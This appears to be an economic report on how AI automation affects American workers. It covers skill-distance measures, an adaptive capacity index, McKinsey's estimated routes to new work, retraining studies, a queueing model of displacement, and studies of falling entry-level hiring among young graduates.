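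Despite the headline in Black Enterprise, the numbers cover everyone who changed employers, including people who quit. They do not show who lost a job or whether automation was involved. Someone might accept lower pay to move closer to family or leave a failing company. Weak hiring would also produce more pay cuts. Revelio Labs reports that the typical new hire has about two more years of experience than in 2019, and that entry-level workers move between employers about 40 percent less often.

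AI also probably does not explain most of the change, because the cuts expected from it are small. Black Enterprise cites a survey of chief financial officers whose answers imply that AI would eliminate about 502,000 American jobs, or 0.4 percent, roughly half of them in white-collar work.

A similar problem affects Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026), which found that 38.5 percent of job changers moved to a different type of work, up from 35 percent in 2019. The figure includes both people leaving declining fields and people moving into growing ones such as AI engineering. To identify an effect of automation, researchers would need to compare dismissed workers from highly exposed occupations with those from less exposed ones, before and after companies adopted the technology.

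### How far the findings apply to graduates

Studies differ on whether a degree helps displaced workers. Lichtenberg reports that younger, college-educated and urban workers in the Goldman Sachs study lost about half as much over ten years as others displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and moved into jobs that required more analysis. But Braxton and Taska found that rising computer requirements cost people with at least 14 years of schooling the same percentage of pay as everyone else. Both may be right, because Braxton and Taska measured pay within about three years of the job loss, and graduates' pay may fall as far as others' at first but recover faster. Their more educated group also includes people with two years of college and no bachelor's degree.

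Evidence from factory robots is less reassuring. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 18 million résumés from 2000 to 2017 to estimate expected career earnings in each occupation and area, including earnings from later moves to other jobs. One more robot per thousand workers lowered expected career earnings by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About a third of the fall came from a lower chance of moving into better-paid occupations, and the rest from lower wages. College-educated workers lost about as much as others. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, probably because they had committed to one line of work and still had many years left in it.

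These effects are on whole local labour markets, including people whose jobs robots did not directly affect, and are concentrated in manufacturing areas. They apply to office workers only by analogy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that AI could similarly block career paths, as people whose tasks it takes over compete for other white-collar jobs.

No study has yet run long enough to measure lasting losses among graduates whose office jobs AI eliminated. Applying the Goldman Sachs result to them assumes they can still move up into analytical work, as earlier graduates did when computers took over routine tasks. Language models now do some of that analytical work too, and Revelio Labs found that job postings for data analysts fell by 15 percent over two years. A displaced claims clerk with a degree may still be more adaptable than one without, but the jobs that made this adaptability valuable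 may be harder to get.

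## How far away a comparable job is

A displaced claims clerk's prospects depend partly on how many other jobs use the same skills. Economists measure this with skill distance, a number for how much the skill requirements of two occupations differ. Researchers have recently combined it with data on savings, age and location to estimate which workers could find new work if AI took over their jobs.

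### Comparing two lists of skills

Researchers first describe each occupation as a list of numbers, one for each skill. In American studies the numbers often come from O\*NET's importance ratings for skills and work activities. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, convert these ratings to percentiles so that all skills are on the same scale. If an occupation scores 90 for record-keeping, record-keeping matters more in that occupation than in the jobs of 90 percent of workers.

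The table gives invented percentiles for three skills in three occupations.

| Skill | Claims processor | Customer service representative | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Keeping records | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Handling equipment | 20 | 20 | 90 |

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two lists. It multiplies the two occupations' numbers for each skill, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 115.8 for the claims processor, 80.6 for the customer service representative and 104.9 for the electrician.

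Customer service: (70 × 60 + 90 × 50 + 20 × 20) / (115.8 × 80.6) = 0.98

Electrician: (70 × 50 + 90 × 20 + 20 × 90) / (115.8 × 104.9) = 0.58

Skill distance is 1 minus the similarity, so customer service is 0.02 away from claims processing and electrical work is 0.42 away.

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the skills two jobs need and ignores the levels. An occupation with half the claims processor's scores (35, 45 and 10) would be at a distance of zero from it. The distance is also the same in both directions, although moving to a job that needs less skill is usually easier than moving to one that needs more, as with the air traffic controller and the crossing guard described earlier.

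Researchers can test the distance measure by comparing it with the moves workers actually make. Suppose 1,000 claims processors change occupation in a year, and customer service takes 4 percent of all job changers in the economy. If skills made no difference, about 40 of the 1,000 would go into customer service. If 120 do, the move is three times as common as chance predicts. A useful measure should give short distances to common moves and long distances to rare ones. It will never fit perfectly, because people also choose jobs for their pay and location, and some jobs require a licence.

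Displaced workers' pay provides another check. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston in which workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skills caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did.

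A comparable job must also offer similar pay, which skill distance does not measure. In an older blog post, *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, Horton looked for large occupations that paid about as much as truck driving and that a driver could do with little training. There were many, because jobs that require little training are open to almost anyone. An accountant had few such alternatives. Horton concluded that specialists have the most to lose from automation.

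Bookkeeping clerks earned $18.74 an hour in Horton's data. Of the large occupations listed within two dollars of that wage, only secretaries did office work. The others were construction labourers, repair workers, quality inspectors, car mechanics and long-haul truck drivers. For a displaced clerk, the jobs with similar pay may therefore be mostly different from those with similar skills.

### The adaptive capacity index

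Manning and Aguirre combined skill distance with three other measures into an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could manage a job change if they had to. It covers 356 occupations that account for 95.9 percent of the US workforce.

Manning and Aguirre's index includes savings, measured as the occupation's median liquid wealth, which leaves out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt such as credit card balances. People with savings can search longer before they have to accept a job, but the evidence that a longer search leads to better pay is weak. In one study they cite, severance worth two months' earnings lengthened the search but had no economically significant effect on wages.

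A large share of workers aged 55 or older counts against an occupation. Local job density is the number of jobs of all kinds per square mile where the occupation's workers live. It matters because a city offers more openings than a small town.

The fourth part, transferable skills, averages an occupation's similarity to all the others, giving more weight to occupations that are large or that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow:

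Tᵢ = Σⱼ Eⱼ sᵢⱼ (1 + gⱼ) / Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 + gⱼ)

Here Tᵢ is the transferability of skills from occupation i, Eⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two, and gⱼ is the projected growth of j from 2024 to 2034. Suppose the claims processor's only alternatives are 2 million customer service jobs, which the Bureau expects to decline by 5 percent, and 1 million electrician jobs, which it expects to grow by 10 percent. Then

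T = (2 × 0.98 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.58 × 1.10) / (2 × 0.95 + 1 × 1.10) = 0.83

To combine the four parts, Manning and Aguirre calculate how many standard deviations each occupation is above or below average on each, and reverse the sign for age. They average the four results with equal weights, then rank the occupations from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 30 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 30 percent of American workers.

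In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared their index of adaptive capacity with the β exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million, or about 70 percent, were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers, were in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Women hold 86 percent of those 6.1 million jobs.

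| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30% | 229,000 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50% | 15% | 157,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
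| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |

General office clerks and secretaries make up about two-thirds of the 6.1 million. The total excludes claims clerks and receptionists, whose score of 30 percent is just above the cut-off of 25 percent. Raising the cut-off to just past 30 percent would add them, along with interpreters and tax preparers, and bring the total to about 7.4 million.

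The scores describe occupations, so they may fit a particular graduate badly. A 25-year-old secretary with a degree gets the same 14 percent score as a 60-year-old colleague. The younger secretary's age and education should make it easier to move, though the older one probably has more savings.

### Testing the index

The index predicts how easily people could move, using characteristics that mattered after past job losses. It does not track actual moves out of jobs that AI eliminated. Manning and Aguirre gave the four parts equal weight for simplicity, so large savings can make up for skills that few other employers want in a person's score.

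Savings also explain much of why exposed workers tend to score well on the index. Exposure has a correlation of 0.50 with the index, 0.59 with savings, 0.43 with local job density and only 0.23 with transferable skills. The 26.5 million are well placed largely because they have money and live near many employers, and less because their skills are in demand elsewhere. Accountants and computer programmers have savings, but their skills are specialised or their workforce is older, so they rank only in the middle of the highly exposed group.

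"Above average" is also a relative rank. It means better placed than half of American workers, so the 26.5 million figure would stay the same if every worker's prospects of finding a new job worsened equally.

A larger problem is that transferable skills help less if the destination jobs are also exposed to automation. This is likely because occupations that need similar skills involve similar tasks, so a model that can do one can probably do much of the other. The natural alternatives for a claims clerk include receptionist, secretary and payroll clerk, which are all in the most exposed quarter of occupations.

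The formula for T allows for this only through the projected growth rates, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. In the example above, if AI halved the number of customer service jobs instead of reducing them by 5 percent, T would fall from 0.83 to 0.77, even though a million of the claims processor's best alternatives would have disappeared. T hides most of this loss because it averages over all occupations, and the remaining jobs count towards the average even if the worker would find it hard to get one.

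Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from local job losses, such as plant closures, and they expect the index to work best when one person loses a job and related occupations remain stable. If AI affects a group of related occupations at once, the number of openings may matter more than who the worker is. Heck argued in testimony to the US Senate that AI will change how workers move between jobs as well as the jobs themselves.

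### McKinsey's estimate of routes to new work

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans, or 7 percent of employees, may have to change occupation by 2035. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much this reduces the demand for labour. The report also tries to assess the routes open to these workers.

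Most of the 11 million would also have to change fields, for example from retail to healthcare. These moves would average 770,000 a year, 3.6 times the historical rate, according to *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026). About as many people a year changed fields between 2019 and 2022, but that surge was brief.

Ramírez and colleagues judged each route by whether the new occupation is growing, how many of its skills the worker already has, whether pay holds up, and how long any legally required credentials take to get. They then classed the routes as direct, "winding" or "unpaved". The exact shares in the table come from Neely (2026), *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, a blog post that relies on another summary of the report, but they match the report's own "one in seven" and "almost half".

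| Route | Share of the 11 million | Number of workers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14% | 1.5 million | Similar skills, no pay cut, under six months' training |
| Winding | 41% | 4.5 million | Up to two years' retraining, or a pay cut |
| Unpaved | 45% | 5.0 million | Large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials |

Everyone in the model has at least one route, but Ramírez and colleagues note that barriers can block any of the routes in practice.

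The 14 percent is far lower than Manning and Aguirre's 70 percent, but the two figures measure different things. McKinsey counts only workers it expects will have to move, many of them in low-paid clerical and retail jobs, and applies a fixed standard to each route. Manning and Aguirre rank everyone in highly exposed occupations, including managers and software developers who may never lose their jobs.

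*McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin and Kutcher, 2026) gives the example of an administrative assistant who wants to become a project manager. Assistants already plan, schedule, coordinate and document decisions, and these tasks make up about 58 percent of a project manager's work. They would still have to learn forecasting, quality management and project-scheduling methods. Project managers earn more and the occupation is growing, but many job advertisements ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate.

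Here a degree could directly help a displaced office worker. More than a third of American secretaries and administrative assistants have one, and those workers need the certificate and the missing skills but not several more years of college. Another example in the article shows that skill overlap alone is a poor guide. A packager has about 52 percent of the skills for production fabrication, less than the assistant has for project management, but production fabrication doesn't require a credential.

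Catlin reports that 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. The law requires it in 38 percent of growing jobs, mostly where safety is at stake, and employers prefer it in the other 47 percent. Employers could therefore drop more than half of these requirements. Location is another obstacle, because 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done remotely.

All of these numbers are, as Ramírez and colleagues say, outputs of a consultancy's model. Estrada's Fortune article *McKinsey* (2026) reports one of them, that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035. In the model, this reduces demand by the equivalent of only about 36 million jobs, less than a quarter of the current total, because Ramírez and colleagues assume that automated hours do not translate one for one into lost jobs. They also assume that an ageing population, rising living standards, construction and the AI industry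 will create demand for more than 40 million jobs, including occupations that do not exist yet.

If any of these assumptions is too optimistic, more workers will have to move and they will have fewer jobs to move to. The timing is also uncertain. In 2023 McKinsey expected 12 million Americans to need new occupations by 2030, and it now expects about the same number by 2035.

### Whether retraining shortens the distance

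Most workers without a direct route to a comparable job would need training. In the United States, the main public programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, pays for job training for people on low incomes and laid-off workers. Anyone can also get help looking for work at the public job centres.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses the programme's records to examine whether training helps people from AI-exposed jobs. The records cover more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023 and, for some trainees, list their old occupation, the one they trained for and the one they ended up in. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed occupations.

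Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Looking only at trainees' own earnings before and after would be misleading, because people often enter training just after their pay has dropped, and some of that pay would have recovered anyway. Both people in a pair had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with a similar level of AI exposure. Among people who met those conditions, the researchers chose the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location and other characteristics. They then compared the pairs' earnings for three quarters before the programme and three quarters after it.

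In this first version of the study, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, in 2010 prices. That gain was about 14 percent of their previous earnings and about 25 percent less than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29 percent less than the average for the exposed group.

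In the revised version, which adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that workers from exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter from training before 2020 and about $3,000 from 2022 to 2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI, and less to courses that teach skills for working with AI. In the first version, they also linked the higher gains to the unusually tight labour market, when employers had to consider applicants they would normally have turned down. If that is the main reason, the gains would shrink in a slump, when more people need them.

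Nursing assistants who retrained often became registered nurses, which raised their pay without changing their exposure to AI. Customer service representatives who retrained tended to move to physical jobs such as truck driving and moving furniture. Some of them may have earned more, but their new work is not comparable in skill.

Paralegals scored highest on the study's index of "AI retrainability", which gives higher scores to moves into better-paid and more AI-exposed work. Some became insurance claims clerks. By Manning and Aguirre's measure, that occupation is highly exposed and its workers would have difficulty changing jobs, so a trainee who counts as a success may soon have to retrain again.

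Matching makes the comparison fairer but not equivalent to an experiment, because people who sign up for months of training may be more determined than those who only ask for help with job search. The matched pairs had earned similar amounts before the programme, even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings, which supports the comparison. Most records lacked occupation codes, so the main sample of about 108,000 matched trainees is small compared with the full records. Trainees mostly have lower incomes, so the results may not apply to a displaced analyst with a degree.

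Gains took longer to appear in a randomised trial of the programme's predecessor, which assigned some jobseekers to advice and job search help alone and offered others training as well. The group offered training took about two years to catch up with the other group's earnings, as *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) recounts. The trial measured earnings from the day of assignment, so it included the time people spent in class instead of working. Hyman and colleagues began measuring after people had left the programme, so their quarterly gains do not account for earnings lost during training.

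Training can cost a displaced worker a lot in lost wages. Suppose a clerk could start a job at $10,000 a quarter tomorrow, or train for two quarters without pay. Training costs her $20,000 in wages. If she then earns $3,000 more a quarter, she is ahead after about seven quarters of work. If she earns $1,000 more, it takes five years. Someone without savings may have to turn down training even if it would pay off, which is a good reason for the adaptive capacity index to include savings.

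Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, report less favourable results for the same programme. They analysed about 23 million records from 2017 onwards and included everyone who used the programme, whether or not they trained. Only about 5 percent of participants received any retraining. Among participants with usable job records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry.

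Jacobs and Canedy scored each person from −1 to 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job was less routine. The average was 0.05, almost all of it from pay. The study has no comparison group, so some of that gain may be recovery from an unusually bad spell. It also leaves out people who did not find work, which makes the programme look better than it was. Apprenticeships had the best results, but in 2023–24 they made up only 2 percent of the programme's training.

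The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Hyman and colleagues measured what training did for the few who got it, while Jacobs and Canedy found that the programme as a whole rarely moves people into a different kind of work. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine the work was rather than its exposure to AI, so a clerk who moved into less routine office work would count as a success even if the new job were more exposed.

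The programme is also small. It issues around 200,000 training vouchers a year at a cost of $500 million, or about $2,500 each. That might pay for a short certificate, but not for the degree that many employers ask for when they advertise for project managers.

### When displacement outruns absorption

Only a limited number of people can retrain or find new work in a year, so the speed of automation matters as well as the total. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which automation eventually does 35 percent of the work. Employers have already automated a tenth of that work at the start. Automating the rest displaces workers equal to 31.5 percent of the workforce, at either of two speeds.

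| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in the peak year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| Workers displaced in total, as a share of the workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Displaced workers join a queue for new work. The number who complete the move each year is

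M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most the economy can absorb in a year, and ρ (rho) is how fast people would get through if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, based on records from the US training programme, which means an average wait of about nine and a half months. In the main scenario, Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce, equal to the slow path's peak rate of displacement.

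If 2 percent of the workforce is in the queue, the formula gives M = 1.6 percent a year, so the average wait is about 15 months. If 10 percent is in the queue, M rises only to 2.6 percent, almost the maximum, and the wait is nearly four years. As the wait grows, more people retire, claim disability benefits or otherwise stop looking for work. Those who do move into new occupations arrive in larger groups, which temporarily lowers pay there.

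Each displaced worker also makes the queue longer for everyone else. Levy Yeyati calculates that, in the slow scenario, one more displacement at the peak costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Employers have no reason to consider this when deciding when to automate, so they may adopt the technology faster than is good for society. But faster adoption also brings the economic benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati estimates that the fast path is better overall only if automation eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2 percent, counting the value of free time to people who stop working.

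Levy Yeyati took the 8 percent in the slow scenario from the January 2024 survey of displaced workers and used it as an input. The rise to 26 percent is the model's result, and it depends on how many people the economy can absorb each year, which nobody has measured. If the economy can absorb only half as many as assumed, the share leaving the labour force is 24 percent in the slow scenario and 45 percent in the fast one. Formal training at its current size would do little to raise the number absorbed. The public programme trained 37,119 laid-off workers in the 2024 programme year. At that rate, it would take about six years to train all of the country's claims and policy processing clerks, even if it trained no one else.

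The model also assumes that all automated work displaces workers, but employers can often reduce staff through retirements or give people other tasks. McKinsey's estimate of 11 million people changing occupation over about nine years is around 0.8 percent of the workforce a year. At that steady rate and with the same capacity, Levy Yeyati's formula gives an average wait of about eleven months, only slightly longer than with no crowding.

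## New graduates who take lower-paid work, and the workers they push out

Employers can shrink an occupation without displacing anyone, as the insurer in the earlier example did by not replacing clerks who retired. Jobs eliminated this way don't appear in the government's survey of displaced workers.

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, of whom 100 leave each year, and employers decide they need only 950. If they fill 50 of the 100 vacancies, employment falls by 5 percent but hiring falls by half. The people already in the occupation keep their jobs, so the cut affects people trying to enter it, many of them new graduates. A technology could therefore make first jobs much harder to find while barely changing total employment. Several studies published in 2026 tried to measure this effect in the United States, and their results seem at first to conflict.

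### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings on the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent.

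About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Exposed occupations employed 57 percent of the age group at the start, so their losses alone would have cut its total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other jobs offset most of that, so the total fell by 1.9 percent. Some people who would once have become junior analysts presumably took less exposed jobs instead, though the payroll figures can't show how many.

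The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave them after 2022, and the drop was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. A wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. An economist at the Dallas Fed also concluded that young people entering the labour force were finding jobs more slowly.

The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent more for each standard deviation that an occupation's Claude use leaned towards automation. Use that helped workers do their tasks had no clear effect on employment at that age, and it went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, because a general hiring freeze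 would not obviously produce it.

ADP's sample, however, has more large firms and fewer shops and restaurants than the economy as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. The ADP figure for the same period was 13.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

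### Following graduates by major

Studies of occupations miss graduates who never get into the occupation they trained for. Orr, Tucker and Warren, economists affiliated with the Census Bureau, avoided this in *Graduating into Disruption* by linking degree records to earnings records and following graduates of each major wherever they worked. The exposure of major m is

Eₘ = Σₒ sₘₒ eₒ

where sₘₒ is the share of the major's recent graduates who worked in occupation o before ChatGPT, and eₒ is that occupation's exposure score. If 60 percent of a major's graduates went into jobs scored 0.8 and 40 percent into jobs scored 0.3, the major scores 0.60. Because the shares date from before ChatGPT, a later move into restaurant work does not make the major look less exposed.

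They then sorted the majors into ten groups by exposure and compared graduating classes over time. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering were among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education were among the least (Palmer 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*). In the most exposed group, the chance of having any job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that usually hire these graduates, and the rest came from a shift towards industries such as restaurants and retail.

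Suppose graduates in the usual industries earn $60,000 and those in shops and restaurants earn $30,000. For a change of industry alone to lower a class's average pay by 6.5 percent, or $3,900, about one graduate in eight (13 percent) would have to move to shops and restaurants. The earnings records list the employer's industry, not the job, so an accountant at a supermarket chain's head office counts as working in retail.

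The timing is less clear than the main result, because earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening before ChatGPT, though they fell much further afterwards (Hill 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). The results also describe changes rather than levels. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, compared the Census results with New York Fed data on pay by major and found that computing graduates still earn more than most others.

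### Unemployment in the summer of 2026

Most American students graduate in spring and look for work over the summer, when unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, therefore compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. They used the government's monthly household survey and looked at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

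Unemployment among new graduates did not spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young workers without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who said they wanted a job but had not looked for one in the past four weeks, whom the official rate leaves out. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

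Evidence from France and Canada is also mixed. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

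### How these results can all be true

The studies measure different things. A computing graduate who takes a restaurant job lowers the average earnings of the major and may reduce the number of young workers in exposed occupations, but is not counted as unemployed. The French result closely matches the American payroll data. In both, employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, with no visible loss of existing jobs.

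The damage is concentrated in a small group. If the most exposed majors account for a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by half a point. Smaller falls in other exposed majors would add to that, but a survey of 60,000 households would have trouble detecting a change that small among people aged 22 to 25. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Dallas Fed, calculated that the decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs would have raised national unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, even if every missing worker had become unemployed.

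Fairlie and Wu tested only whether the summer of 2026 was worse than the four summers before it, so their test would not detect a job market that was already bad and had stopped getting worse. The Census results suggest that much of the damage was done in 2023 and 2024. SIEPR reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

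Another difficulty is that comparing graduates with young people without degrees can hide a rise in graduate unemployment. Suppose unemployment rises from 6 to 7 percent among graduates, and some graduates take jobs that people without degrees would have had, which raises unemployment in that group from 10 to 11 percent. The gap stays at 4 points, so the comparison shows no effect. In the payroll study, by contrast, graduates who move into less exposed jobs raise employment in the comparison group, which makes the 19 percent gap larger than the loss of exposed jobs alone would.

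### Other explanations for weak hiring

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back before ChatGPT existed. If that correction explained the payroll results, the gap should disappear when technology jobs are excluded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they left out computer occupations, and an only slightly smaller one when they left out technology firms. This test is harder to apply to the Census study because computing majors make up so much of its most exposed group. Hill thinks AI is probably adding to graduates' difficulties, but that the hiring correction may have caused some of them.

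Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames them along with trade uncertainty and slower immigration, and argues that the industries most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to such shocks (Fortune, 2026). In the payroll data, occupations exposed to AI were if anything less sensitive to interest rates than others, because construction and similar work is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Adjusting for that sensitivity left the estimate for young workers at about 18 points. But the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of high rates on office work.

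Tucker tested the effect of interest rates in a different way in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau study of hiring by industry and state. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of these groups over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. By Tucker's estimate, interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points, but not how suddenly hiring dropped.

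Hiring rates in Tucker's data had largely recovered by early 2025, but firms were still offering fewer first jobs than before, because the rate is a share of their young employees and they had fewer of them. A firm with 100 young employees that hires 20 a quarter has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it shrinks to 88 young employees, it reaches the same rate by hiring only 17 or 18.

A general slowdown in hiring is probably the most important rival explanation. Few employers are dismissing staff and few are recruiting, which hurts new entrants most because they have no job to keep. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' worsening prospects between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds, and a smaller but meaningful share to AI-related openings. The economists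 Rodgers and Kassens link about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to employers' growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. Both AI findings concern advertisements for people with skills such as machine learning. They show that employers want different graduates, but not that software has replaced junior staff.

The slowdown could also hit exposed jobs harder even if AI had no effect. Those jobs more often require a degree, so people usually start them at 22 or later and depend on hiring at the ages the payroll study covers. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that do not require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both. The slowdown therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it may well account for much of the rise in graduate unemployment. Money's analysis of New York Fed data found that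 recent graduates have had higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole since 2018, years before chatbots could have replaced them.

Remote work is harder to rule out. New employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms whose staff work from home have less reason to hire beginners, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones exposed to AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Remote work and AI exposure each predicted a fall in the share of junior hires when analysed separately. When both were included, remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply. According to The Daily Upside, economists at the New York Fed attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic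 to remote work, and Fairlie and Wu found some sign of the same link in the summer of 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree. In their data, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from about 18 to 15 points, and the gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires, which suggests that the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and they measured seniority with a code for each job instead of the worker's age.

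Adjusting for education weakens the payroll result most. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effect of education from that of AI exposure. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

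Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. It had risen about 13 points by mid-2020, during the pandemic, but by November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since dropped about 17 points below that. The end of a temporary boom would explain the return to the old level, but not such a long fall below it. On this evidence, AI probably explains part of the decline in first jobs in exposed occupations, perhaps a large part, while most of the weakness in the wider graduate market has other causes.

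### How long a poor start lasts

How much a graduate loses by taking a shop job at 22 depends on how quickly they find a better one. The best evidence comes from people who left college in recessions. Students have little control over the state of the economy when they graduate, so the difference between a class that graduates in a recession and one that doesn't is mostly due to timing rather than ability.

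Kahn (2010), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Each additional percentage point of national unemployment at graduation lowered their initial wages by 6 to 7 percent, and they were still earning 2.5 percent less after 15 years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found a smaller and shorter loss among Canadian men in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by about 5 percentage points, cost graduates 9 percent of their earnings at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. These graduates had started at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones. Those from less advantaged backgrounds moved more slowly, and some never caught up.

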